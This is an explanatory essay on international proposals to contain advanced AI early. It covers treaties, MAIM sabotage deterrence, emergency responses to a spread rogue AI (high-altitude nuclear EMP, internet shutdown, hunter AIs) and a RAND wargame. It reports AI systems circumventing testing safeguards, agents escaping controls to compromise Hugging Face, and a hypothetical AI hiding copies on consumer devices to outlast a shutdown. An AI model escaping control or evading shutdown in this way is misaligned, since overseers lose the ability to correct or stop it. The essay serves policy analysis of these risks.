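# Proposals to contain advanced AI early by international action without causing another catastrophe

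## What early containment of AI means and how it could itself cause a catastrophe

Containing artificial intelligence (AI) means preventing anyone from building a dangerous AI system, or preventing such a system from spreading and acting once it exists. Containment is early when states act before anyone has proved the danger. The main target is artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many writers also discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent humans at most such tasks and might soon lead to ASI. Proposals rely on treaties and inspections, but some also rely on sabotage, air strikes or the emergency shutdown of computer networks. Several of these methods could themselves cause a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a tyranny that nobody can remove.

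On 21 September 2026, leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of the President of Finland. They cited AI systems that had circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and they asked United Nations members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. Neither the United States nor China signed. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). In November, six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), promising a common framework for evaluating the most capable models and managing their risks, including loss of control. Neither text commits a government to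 halting AI development. Some legislators want to go further and ban superintelligent AI. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported bills in the United States and the United Kingdom, and *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) described an American bill that would make the ban permanent.

### The case for acting before proof

Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". The reasoning depends on how developers make AI systems. Training is the long computation that creates or changes a model. Inference is running a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Both need compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP.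 The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People often measure a stock of computing power in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply as much.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that waiting would leave governments with worse options. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that favours an international halt. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous capabilities, so a government that waits for clear evidence may get it only after the dangerous model exists. Control would then be harder. Before such a model exists, inspectors can concentrate on large training runs, which need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Afterwards, they must also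 monitor inference (the running of a trained model), because anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. While governments wait, chips also spread to more owners, and states may build secret facilities.

Better algorithms add to the problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend held for five years, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1/243 as much. Inspectors would have to track ever smaller clusters of chips, and eventually ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

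This argument supports early action but also implies limits to it. A cap on training runs becomes less effective as algorithms improve, so a treaty that leaves research alone does little more than gain time. A treaty that also restricts research must intrude on scientists' work. The argument also doesn't establish that ASI would be dangerous. The evidence for that is largely misbehaviour by existing systems, theoretical reasoning and expert opinion. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks.

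The dilemma predates the current debate about AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothetical example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. He hypothesised that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states have limited power to police individuals, the world has limited power to govern states, and people have very diverse motives. He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade.

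If a single person could destroy a city, prevention would have to be almost perfect. Bostrom illustrated this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers intervene. He estimated that at $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. He also argued that it would take years to build, while disaster could follow within hours or days of the danger becoming clear. He did not recommend building it. He left open whether his "vulnerable world hypothesis" is true, and did not judge the overall balance of arguments about surveillance and world government.

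AI fits this picture only in part. Bostrom's most intrusive remedy is meant for a technology that individuals can use, but only states and rich companies can currently run the largest AI projects. For now, AI looks more like another of his cases, in which powerful states have strong incentives to do something destructive and there is no way to bind them. Closer surveillance of citizens would do little to solve that problem, and Bostrom thought it might even make conflict between states worse. But if the compute requirement keeps falling, AI will become more like the case of the glass and the battery, where individuals can do the damage. Advocates of early action see this as a reason to start while control still means watching data centres rather than people.

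### Agreements, violations and the time to respond

Verification means checking whether a party keeps to the limits it agreed to. States can monitor one another from a distance using "national technical means", such as satellites and signals collection. They can also send inspectors, and a treaty may allow challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Enforcement is what others do to stop or reverse a violation, from sanctions to force.

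A breakout is a party's rush past the agreed limits, whether secret or open. The response window is the time others have to respond before the breakout becomes decisive. Its length depends heavily on what hardware the agreement leaves in place. Scher and colleagues concede that a violator might move quickly if data centres full of AI chips remain; if the world had scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The window can also shrink while everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that compute keeps growing during a pause, which would let a secret project catch up with the frozen frontier sooner.

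Strictly speaking, preemptive force responds to an attack that is about to happen, as when a state bombs missiles while their crews prepare to launch. Preventive force responds to a threat that someone expects later. A state that bombs a data centre because a rival might train a superintelligence there next year is acting preventively, and it has to defend that choice with a forecast. Writers on AI do not always distinguish the two. Scher and colleagues, for example, call for "preemptive action" against ASI, although their treaty is preventive in this sense. Most early containment is preventive, so opponents can more easily call it aggression, and those who carry it out will find it harder to show that they were right.

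### How containment could cause a catastrophe

A limit on AI development means little unless someone is prepared to enforce it, and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Either might sabotage or strike the other's data centres to stop it from breaking the limit, and the other might retaliate. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what could tempt a state into such an attack. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give reasons to doubt that this would happen. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to eliminate the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over an activity that looks harmless. But they also note that the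 United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that the temptation would be greater if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

Leaders who do not believe in superintelligence will neither sign a treaty against it nor go to war over it. If advocates of containment convince them of the danger, both become more likely. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* therefore rejects threats of attack to enforce controls on AI, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

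Lasting tyranny is a slower danger. Whoever tracks chips, inspects computations and monitors researchers gains powers that can be used for other purposes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse these parts of their proposed treaty, though they think an uncontrolled race would concentrate power even more. Bostrom worried that such abuse might last a long time, because better tools of social control could protect a despotic regime from rebellion, and a world government run by a pernicious movement would have no outside rival to show people a better way. The danger depends on what the authorities have to monitor. Searching home computers would intrude on private life, which auditing large data centres mostly avoids.

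A third danger arises if containment begins after a hostile AI has already spread. Rendall and colleagues think that a superintelligent system could easily copy itself across the internet, as computer viruses do. To remove every copy, a government might have to cut communications or electricity over a wide area, perhaps worldwide. Hospitals, water systems and food supply depend on both, so a long enough shutdown could kill a great many people even if it removed every copy.

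Finally, containment can make a race secret or merely postpone it. Scher and colleagues name covert state projects as one way their agreement could fail, and they foresee leaders having to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project and leaving the agreement and building ASI themselves. A secret programme would have no outside evaluators or public critics, and its managers would have good reason to hurry before someone found it. An open return to racing could also be dangerous, since the competitors might have more chips than when they stopped and trust one another less. Permanent restrictions are not a simple solution, because broad limits also forgo the benefits of AI, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) observes. Most proposals therefore plan for the restrictions to end.

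### The race as the point of comparison

These dangers have to be weighed against those of an uncontrolled race, which Rendall and colleagues group into a "triple risk". First, a state that races may lose, since at most one can win. Second, it may start a war. Racing speeds up the automation of weapons and shortens the time for decisions in a crisis. AI capability is also much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may each believe that they would win. Third, humans could lose control to systems whose goals differ from their own, a risk with no precedent in earlier arms races. Racing makes this more likely because it takes time and resources from safety research and makes cooperation on it harder.

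Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give a longer list of catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 100 million people or are comparably bad. Besides AI takeover and preventive war, the list includes a small group using obedient AI to dominate the world, a series of disruptions that ends in the collapse of social systems, and a gradual transfer of power to machines through competition. They stress that these scenarios rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others.

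They also explain why a state might race anyway. Suppose two states each get 3 units of benefit if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Each state then does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0), even though both would prefer joint restraint to a joint race. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that it describes AI, because they think racing also endangers the winner and may not bring world dominance. Much of the argument over containment depends on whether they are right. If the dilemma holds, an agreement will need strong enforcement because each party will want to cheat; otherwise, the parties mainly need assurance that others are holding back too.

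War, tyranny and social collapse thus appear on both sides of the comparison. A measure lowers the total risk of catastrophe only if it removes more risk than it adds. This is approximately the condition *c* < *r* − *s*, where *r* is the probability of catastrophe if the race continues, *s* is the part of that probability that remains with the measure in place, and *c* is the probability that the measure itself causes a catastrophe. With invented figures of 10% for *r* and 6% for *s*, *c* would have to be below about 4%. Nobody knows the real values, and *s* has to include the risk after a pause ends. The outcomes are also not equally bad, since people could recover from some wars but not from extinction.

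The United States and China may not be in a race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to get there first, and they warn that American talk of a race could provoke one. If they are right, there is less for coercive containment to prevent than its supporters think, and it could create the hostility it was meant to manage.

### Doubts about the threat

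People disagree about whether the threat justifies early containment. Rendall and colleagues write that none of their scenarios "is a foregone conclusion". They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Fearon also expects countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents even against very advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues answer that people once found viruses hard to conceive of too, and that this did not make viruses improbable. Their reply is fair, but it leaves the probability unknown. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, includes differing views on whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive power.

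Others take the danger seriously and still reject containment. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, want the United States to become resilient enough to avoid strategic disaster whatever course the technology takes, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should build up a lead and then use part of it for safety. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China would not attack first. More generally, Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that the world is becoming more vulnerable in the way Bostrom feared, and he warned against relying too much on governance.

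### Four questions for every proposal

The trigger for action can be a fixed number, such as a limit on training FLOP, or a judgement that a model has become dangerous. A fixed number is easy to state and can be checked before any harm occurs, but it may have little to do with actual danger. A judgement is more relevant but much easier to dispute. Whichever is used, an early trigger leaves more time to act but produces more false alarms.

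The decision to contain AI could rest with one government acting alone, a council of the great powers or a wider international body. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes one arrangement in which signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can stop development by withholding its key. That would make a halt quick, but it would also let each member shut down the others' AI development.

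A containment measure can work only if detection, decision and action all fit inside the response window. A procedure that requires months of negotiation is of little use against a breakout that takes weeks, but allowing only hours makes mistakes more likely.

Containment measures differ in what they endanger and whom they could harm. A strike on a nuclear-armed state puts both its population and the attacker's at risk. An inspection may expose a company's secrets. A network shutdown would also harm people in countries that never built advanced AI and had no say in the decision.

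## Emergency shutdown after an AI has spread

The latest attempt at containment would come after a hostile AI had copied itself to computers around the world. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, explained in Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) that he studied this case because people kept proposing drastic remedies without asking whether they would work, or whether they would cause as many problems as they solved.

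Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, calls an AI "rogue" when it operates outside human control and in ways its developers and users did not intend. He considered only the most extreme incidents, in which the AI has spread worldwide or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the continuity of the United States government. He looked for measures that might work worldwide and that the United States could take alone at short notice, so he excluded milder ones, such as cutting power to particular data centres or isolating part of a network.

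The emergency brakes that AI companies are building are useful mainly before an AI has spread, because they work on computers the company controls and are of little use against copies running elsewhere. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic use AI to watch their own systems for dangerous behaviour and alert staff who can intervene. OpenAI overhauled its procedures after AI agents escaped their intended controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform.

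### Nuclear detonations in space

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer relies largely on a 2010 report by the engineering company Metatech, which explains the mechanism. The explosion emits gamma rays, which knock electrons off air molecules in the upper atmosphere. The Earth's magnetic field turns these electrons in the same direction, creating an electric current that radiates a pulse towards the ground, much as a transmitting antenna would. The pulse lasts about a microsecond and induces high voltages in wires and circuits. At the benchmark peak of 50,000 volts per metre, even a one-centimetre conductor would pick up 500 volts. Long wires pick up more, so equipment attached to power and telephone lines is especially exposed. A slower pulse follows and can also damage the power grid.

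The pulse reaches everywhere within sight of the explosion, but it is weak over most of that area. In one case that Metatech modelled, the average field was about a tenth of the peak. Vermeer estimates that a single detonation would produce more than 75% of the peak field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of South Korea. Covering a tenth of the world's land at that strength would take about 150 detonations. Larger warheads would not help much, because the field levels off above a certain explosive yield. The attacker would also have to space out the detonations, because each one ionises the atmosphere, which would weaken the next pulse until the air recovered.

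The best-known test of these effects is Starfish Prime. On 9 July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.45-megaton warhead about 400 km above the Pacific, near Johnston Atoll. About 30 strings of streetlights, roughly 1% of the total, promptly went out in Honolulu, more than 1,400 km away. Vittitoe (1989), in *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?*, concluded that the pulse was responsible. The only damage was to fuses, and he calculated that the voltage had barely been high enough to blow them, which would explain why most of the strings survived.

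Satellites fared worse. The American Physical Society (APS) reports that the test damaged at least a third of the 24 then in orbit. The Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion, and satellites passing through them absorbed radiation long afterwards. Snyder, Putney and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Effects of High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions on Non-Military Satellites* that a detonation at the same height today would immediately endanger up to about 20% of the satellites in low orbit, and a further large fraction over the following months or years. Operators might have to wait for the electrons to decay before launching replacements. Because most satellites do not stay above one country, the losses would affect people far from the explosion.

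Starfish Prime is an imperfect guide to an attack on a rogue AI. Honolulu was far from the explosion, and the strongest field on the ground would require a much lower burst, which would probably do less harm to satellites. Soviet tests over land in 1962 damaged communication lines, diesel generators and radar systems. Hawaii's infrastructure at the time also relied on vacuum tubes and sturdy electromechanical relays, and Metatech expects modern electronics to be more vulnerable.

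However, a windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse's field inside about tenfold, and Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. He sees no practical way to find out how much damage an attack would do without setting off a real pulse. Power lines are easier to damage than shielded computers, so the attack might leave much of the AI's hardware intact while cutting off the electricity and communications people would need to fight it. An AI with shielded robots or backup copies might even end up stronger relative to humanity.

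Other governments could also mistake the operation for a nuclear attack. Vermeer writes that without prior communication and credible signals of intent, it "would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike", and that even partner nations might respond in kind. Governments that saw American missiles heading for their countries could not be sure that the warheads would explode in space until they did, and power and communications might then fail. A government that feared losing its ability to retaliate would have a reason to fire at once. The pauses between detonations would prolong the alarm, and the United States might have to send its reassurances over networks that the AI had already compromised.

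### Shutting down the internet

A global internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from making more copies of itself and existing copies from coordinating. No one can shut down the internet from a single point, because it consists of many separately run networks that exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone companies withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the United States would need to control all these companies at the same time, and most of them are probably based abroad. Automatic safeguards might also reverse the change, and a capable AI might set up new routes through smaller or private networks.

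Vermeer considers the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, an easier target. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers. Nine of these organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Many other servers keep copies of the root records, so the system would keep working for a while after a shutdown, but Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. People would then struggle to reach websites, but an AI could store the numerical addresses and use those instead.

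Physical disconnection would be harder to evade. It would target the exchanges where networks meet and the undersea cables that reportedly carry more than 99% of intercontinental traffic. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But the world has more than 1,000 exchanges and more than 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private links. He considers complete disconnection physically impossible in the time available.

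Even a partial shutdown of the internet could do great harm, because finance, public safety, traffic control, military operations and the control of industrial plants depend on it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) warns that a disruption lasting days could cause supply chains to break down. The shutdown might be hard to keep short, because cutting connections does not erase the AI. The paper describes an AI that hides pieces of itself on many consumer devices, with a small program that monitors the news for signs that the shutdown is ending and then reassembles the AI. Restoring the network too early would bring back the original danger. Authorities would therefore have to find and remove the copies without the internet to help them coordinate, while the harm from the shutdown kept growing.

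### Sending AI against AI

Vermeer's remaining option is to release specialised AI to fight the rogue one. He describes two versions. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves rapidly and use up the computing resources the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would search infected systems for the rogue AI and delete it. Either could in principle follow it around the world, with less damage to infrastructure than the other options. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work, although they remain highly speculative.

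The main difficulty is keeping control of these programs. To compete with an adaptable rogue AI, a hunter might need the same freedom to act and spread, and restrictions that kept it safe might also make it lose. One possible advantage is that people could give the hunter whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered devices. Digital vermin present a similar dilemma. A built-in off switch would let people remove them after the crisis, but the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it first.

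If people lost control of the hunter AI, the world could have two rogue AIs instead of one. The hunter would also have to break into computers in other countries, whose governments might see this as an American cyberattack. Vermeer does not discuss this diplomatic risk in detail, but it would be hard to avoid with any tool that had to work worldwide without waiting for consent.

Vermeer and Gruetzemacher differ on when to use such tools. Vermeer suggests that a hunter could be used first, followed by restrictions on the internet, with nuclear detonations as a last resort. Gruetzemacher would first cut off the infrastructure that the AI depends on, because this would stop the AI sooner, and then use hunters to clean up. Waiting for a hunter to succeed gives the AI more time to spread, but shutting down infrastructure first might obstruct a hunter that needs the same network.

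### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Any of these measures would require leaders to know what they were fighting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise in which RAND explored this problem. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with 11 to 14 participants each time. The participants played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. About a third of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. Each session lasted two hours and had two turns.

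In the first turn, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

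The players' recommendations depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. Players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. Misidentifying the attacker could therefore start a war between the United States and China, the two states that most needed to cooperate.

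Some steps made sense no matter who was to blame. Players wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots. In every run, they also wanted a back channel to China to be set up before any crisis. Once they knew they faced an AI, they discussed counterattacks ranging from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but they were unsure what would work.

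The exercise cannot predict what a real government would do. The players all represented the United States, and the designers wrote the scenario to explore a loss of control over AI. In the second turn, players also received a confirmed answer within a week. In a real crisis, officials might still be arguing over the evidence while their Chinese counterparts reached a different conclusion. The finding about attribution still seems robust, because it follows from the conflict between the responses, not from how often players chose a particular one.

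### Acting early or preparing better

Late containment does the most collateral damage because authorities can no longer target the AI alone. They can cut the power to a dangerous system that runs in one known data centre, but if copies could be anywhere, they have to disable infrastructure that everyone uses. Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how much they disrupt. The mildest disrupts no more than a single data centre, the next restricts networks and computing on a larger scale, and the most severe shuts down critical infrastructure such as power, probably affecting billions of people. He expects the disruption to jump suddenly after the first class, because an AI that has escaped one data centre is unlikely to have reached only two or three others.

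Gruetzemacher proposes that authorities use each class of response only when the threatened damage is roughly as great as the damage the response would cause. The rule is sensible but difficult to apply in an emergency. The most severe measures would require very high confidence that the threat was real, and he concedes that authorities may be unlikely to gain that confidence quickly.

None of this proves that states should halt AI development early. Vermeer deliberately chose measures that one country could take alone and without preparation, so his results partly reflect that choice. He thinks planning with other countries beforehand could make better local, regional and national responses available. He also considers it imperative to prevent the crisis altogether, but he mentions a halt to AI development alongside safety research and AI guardrails without judging which is best. An early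 halt has drawbacks even if no hostile AI would ever have appeared, including the risks of war and tyranny from enforcing it, whereas an emergency shutdown causes harm only if someone orders it.

Gruetzemacher prefers to invest in resilience, which he considers politically easier than slowing AI. To keep containment possible, he proposes measures such as robots that stop working unless equipment under human control regularly renews their authorisation, and power stations with physical off switches that no cyberattack could bypass. Other proposals would make a shutdown less deadly by securing supplies of food, medicine and electricity. A country could do much of this without a treaty and without threatening its rivals. Frelinger and Mueller argue that resilience would also keep more options open for later leaders. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that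 defences that could stop a superintelligence during a takeover attempt would also help if the AI was obeying a hostile state or another malicious user.

But preparation might fail. Gruetzemacher's framework does not cover detection, and he acknowledges that many of his measures may do little unless most of the world adopts them. He hopes that leaders would find it easier to order a less deadly shutdown when they need to, but it would also be easier to order by mistake. There may also be an AI that no emergency measure could contain. People who expect such an AI think late containment would fail, which gives them a stronger reason to act early than its side effects do.

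The case for preparing is therefore much broader than the case for a halt. Even people who think a rogue AI is unlikely have reason to prepare if the cost is modest, but a halt is justified only if it removes enough of the remaining danger to outweigh the risks of enforcing it.

Early action can also be narrower, targeting a particular AI soon after it escapes. Gruetzemacher describes a short "self-exfiltration window" in which a system has escaped but still depends on computers that people can identify. Isolating those computers would do far less harm than a global shutdown. To use this window, governments and companies would need to agree in advance on who can order the isolation and on how much evidence, including when the computers are in another country.

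## Deterrence by threatened sabotage, and strikes on data centres

Governments could also try to prevent a dangerous AI from being built by threatening to sabotage any rival project that comes close. In March 2025, the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed a system of deterrence based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, a state that wanted a monopoly on superintelligence would hold back because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The paper combines MAIM with two other policies: keeping AI that could serve as a weapon away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and using AI to strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces.

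### How the threat would work

The argument for deterrence starts from what a government would fear if a rival built ASI first. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect a state with sole control of ASI to develop weapons much faster than anyone else, perhaps including some that could neutralise other countries' nuclear forces. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use ASI peacefully. If the state lost control of the ASI, everyone would be in danger, including its allies. Other governments would therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not they expected its builders to control it.

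Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. A lead of a few months matters little while progress is steady, but it might become impossible to close if automated research compressed years of progress into those months. Human oversight would also be minimal at that stage.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, restate the argument for the case where the United States leads and China makes the threats. The argument then requires three conditions. China must believe that American ASI would dominate it, China must prefer the risk of war to that outcome, and the United States must prefer limits on its own AI to a war with China. Oscar Delaney, in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, put the chance that China will come to see the danger at about 70%. If the second and third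 conditions were also each 70% likely, given the ones before (a figure invented here for illustration), the chance that all three hold would be about a third.

Hendrycks and his co-authors describe the threatened sabotage as an escalation ladder. It starts with espionage, moves to covert cyberattacks on a training run that make the model late or worse than planned, and ends with physical attacks on data centres. At each step, the target can stop before its rivals do something worse. States could also block the supply of AI hardware, which Hendrycks and Khoja think they could do for months or years.

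Hendrycks and Khoja consider such sabotage feasible with today's technology. Frontier AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is "remarkably lax". Fixing these weaknesses would take a company a long time and make it much less competitive.

Wildeford and Delaney complain that the original paper does not make clear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. It seems to be both. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that states will be tempted to sabotage one another whatever anyone recommends, and propose measures to make this less dangerous. States would discuss their red lines and the steps of the escalation ladder beforehand. They would build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer civilians, and learn to distinguish dangerous projects from those that only run consumer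 services. They would avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals thought they were preparing a bid for dominance. Later, they would accept inspections and other verification. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would lead states to accept these checks, and they expect MAIM to last only some years, until a more stable arrangement can replace it.

The advice against heavy protection is hard to reconcile with the same strategy's requirement that companies secure their models against criminals and terrorists, because that security also makes the models harder for foreign intelligence services to reach. States could perhaps agree to allow strong cybersecurity while leaving data centres exposed to physical attack. But that would remove the mildest forms of sabotage and leave those most likely to start a war.

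### Comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking each other because each would have enough weapons left after an attack to destroy the attacker. MAIM differs from MAD at almost every step.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat should prevent | A nuclear attack | A bid for sole control of superintelligence |
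| What triggers a response | An attack that has begun | Evidence that a rival's project is becoming dangerous |
| What the response does | Punishes the attacker | Disables the project before it succeeds |
| What must stay protected | Each side's means of retaliation | Each side's means of sabotage, while the AI projects stay exposed |
| What the target stands to lose | Its cities | At first, only its AI project |

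A nuclear power can tolerate a rival's arsenal for decades because the weapons do no harm until someone launches them. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), developing the capability is itself grounds for sabotage. Governments therefore have to interpret research and construction that may have innocent purposes, which are more ambiguous than an incoming missile.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear retaliation a reliable threat. Both sides know what counts as an attack, can see it coming and can tell who launched it. The means of retaliation would survive an attack and would almost certainly succeed if used. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM lacks four of these conditions (a clear red line, visibility, attribution and mutual understanding) and that the other three are doubtful.

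In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Michael Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic that kept the Cold War peaceful. MAIM depends on both sides being able and ready to carry out a successful first strike, whereas nuclear peace lasted because neither side could.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they compared MAIM to nuclear deterrence to explain the idea, and that their argument never depended on the two matching. They add that nuclear deterrence has itself survived conditions far from those in the theory. MAIM doesn't require a state to survive an attack and retaliate, because the sabotage comes first. It also doesn't require anyone to identify the saboteur, since developers may fear sabotage regardless of who carries it out. Hendrycks and Khoja see a closer parallel in American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

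This answers the complaint about retaliation, but if MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence, the long absence of nuclear war is no evidence that MAIM would succeed. Iran is also an easier target than China, because it cannot answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Anonymity is also a problem, because the lower steps of the ladder are meant to warn the target that it is going too far. Developers whose training run fails for no apparent reason may instead blame a software fault or the wrong country.

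### What governments can see of a rival's progress

Deterrence by sabotage requires governments to judge how close a rival is to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two ways they could get this wrong. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, conclude that it was racing towards superintelligence and set off a needless attack. Or they might miss a new model design that put China far ahead, and do nothing until it was too late.

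Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but Arnold doubts they reliably measure progress. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised, even though the United States had followed Chinese AI for years. DeepSeek had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors, partly because of better algorithms. To avoid such surprises, intelligence services would also have to follow advances in algorithms, model design and data efficiency. They would have to follow many organisations at once, since at least a dozen American laboratories were developing frontier models when Arnold wrote.

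Arnold thinks China could monitor American AI projects more easily than the United States could monitor Chinese ones, because American companies guard their secrets poorly and China's government has far more freedom to watch people on its own territory. The United States can study the models that Chinese companies release openly, but those reveal little about what the companies hold back. Spying also creates suspicion, because an agent who learns how far a project has advanced may also learn how to copy it. A government that expects sabotage also has good reason to hide its progress or lie about it.

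Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but blame the race for it. They argue that rivals would misjudge each other even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that the inspections they recommend would help. That is true, but a policy of acting on suspicion makes each misjudgement more dangerous.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a government puts the probability that its rival is about to gain decisive superiority at *q*, the harm of being dominated at *D*, and the harm it expects from attacking, including any retaliation, at *W*. An attack that is certain to work looks worthwhile when *qD* > *W*, or *q* > *W*/*D*. A government that considers domination ten times as bad as the consequences of attacking would therefore attack at any probability above 10%. If its estimates were accurate, about nine in ten of the attacks it ordered just above that threshold would be unnecessary.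 If an attack had only an even chance of working, the threshold would rise to 20%. These numbers are invented, but the worse a government thinks domination would be, the less evidence it needs before it attacks. Advocates of MAIM describe domination by a superintelligent rival as a threat to national survival, and the more fully governments believe this, the more likely they are to attack on a false alarm.

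### Where to draw the line

Even with perfect information, a government would have to judge when to act. Wildeford and Delaney expect a "salami slicing" problem, in which a country approaches ASI by many small steps, none of them large enough to justify an attack. A government that waits for an unmistakable step may wait too long, but it will look like the aggressor if it acts on a small one.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. If this were happening in a rival country, they think sabotage would clearly be justified. In practice, the difference between assisted and fully autonomous research depends on how a company divides work between its staff and its AI. Satellite images would not show this, and the company's own managers might disagree about when they had crossed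 the line.

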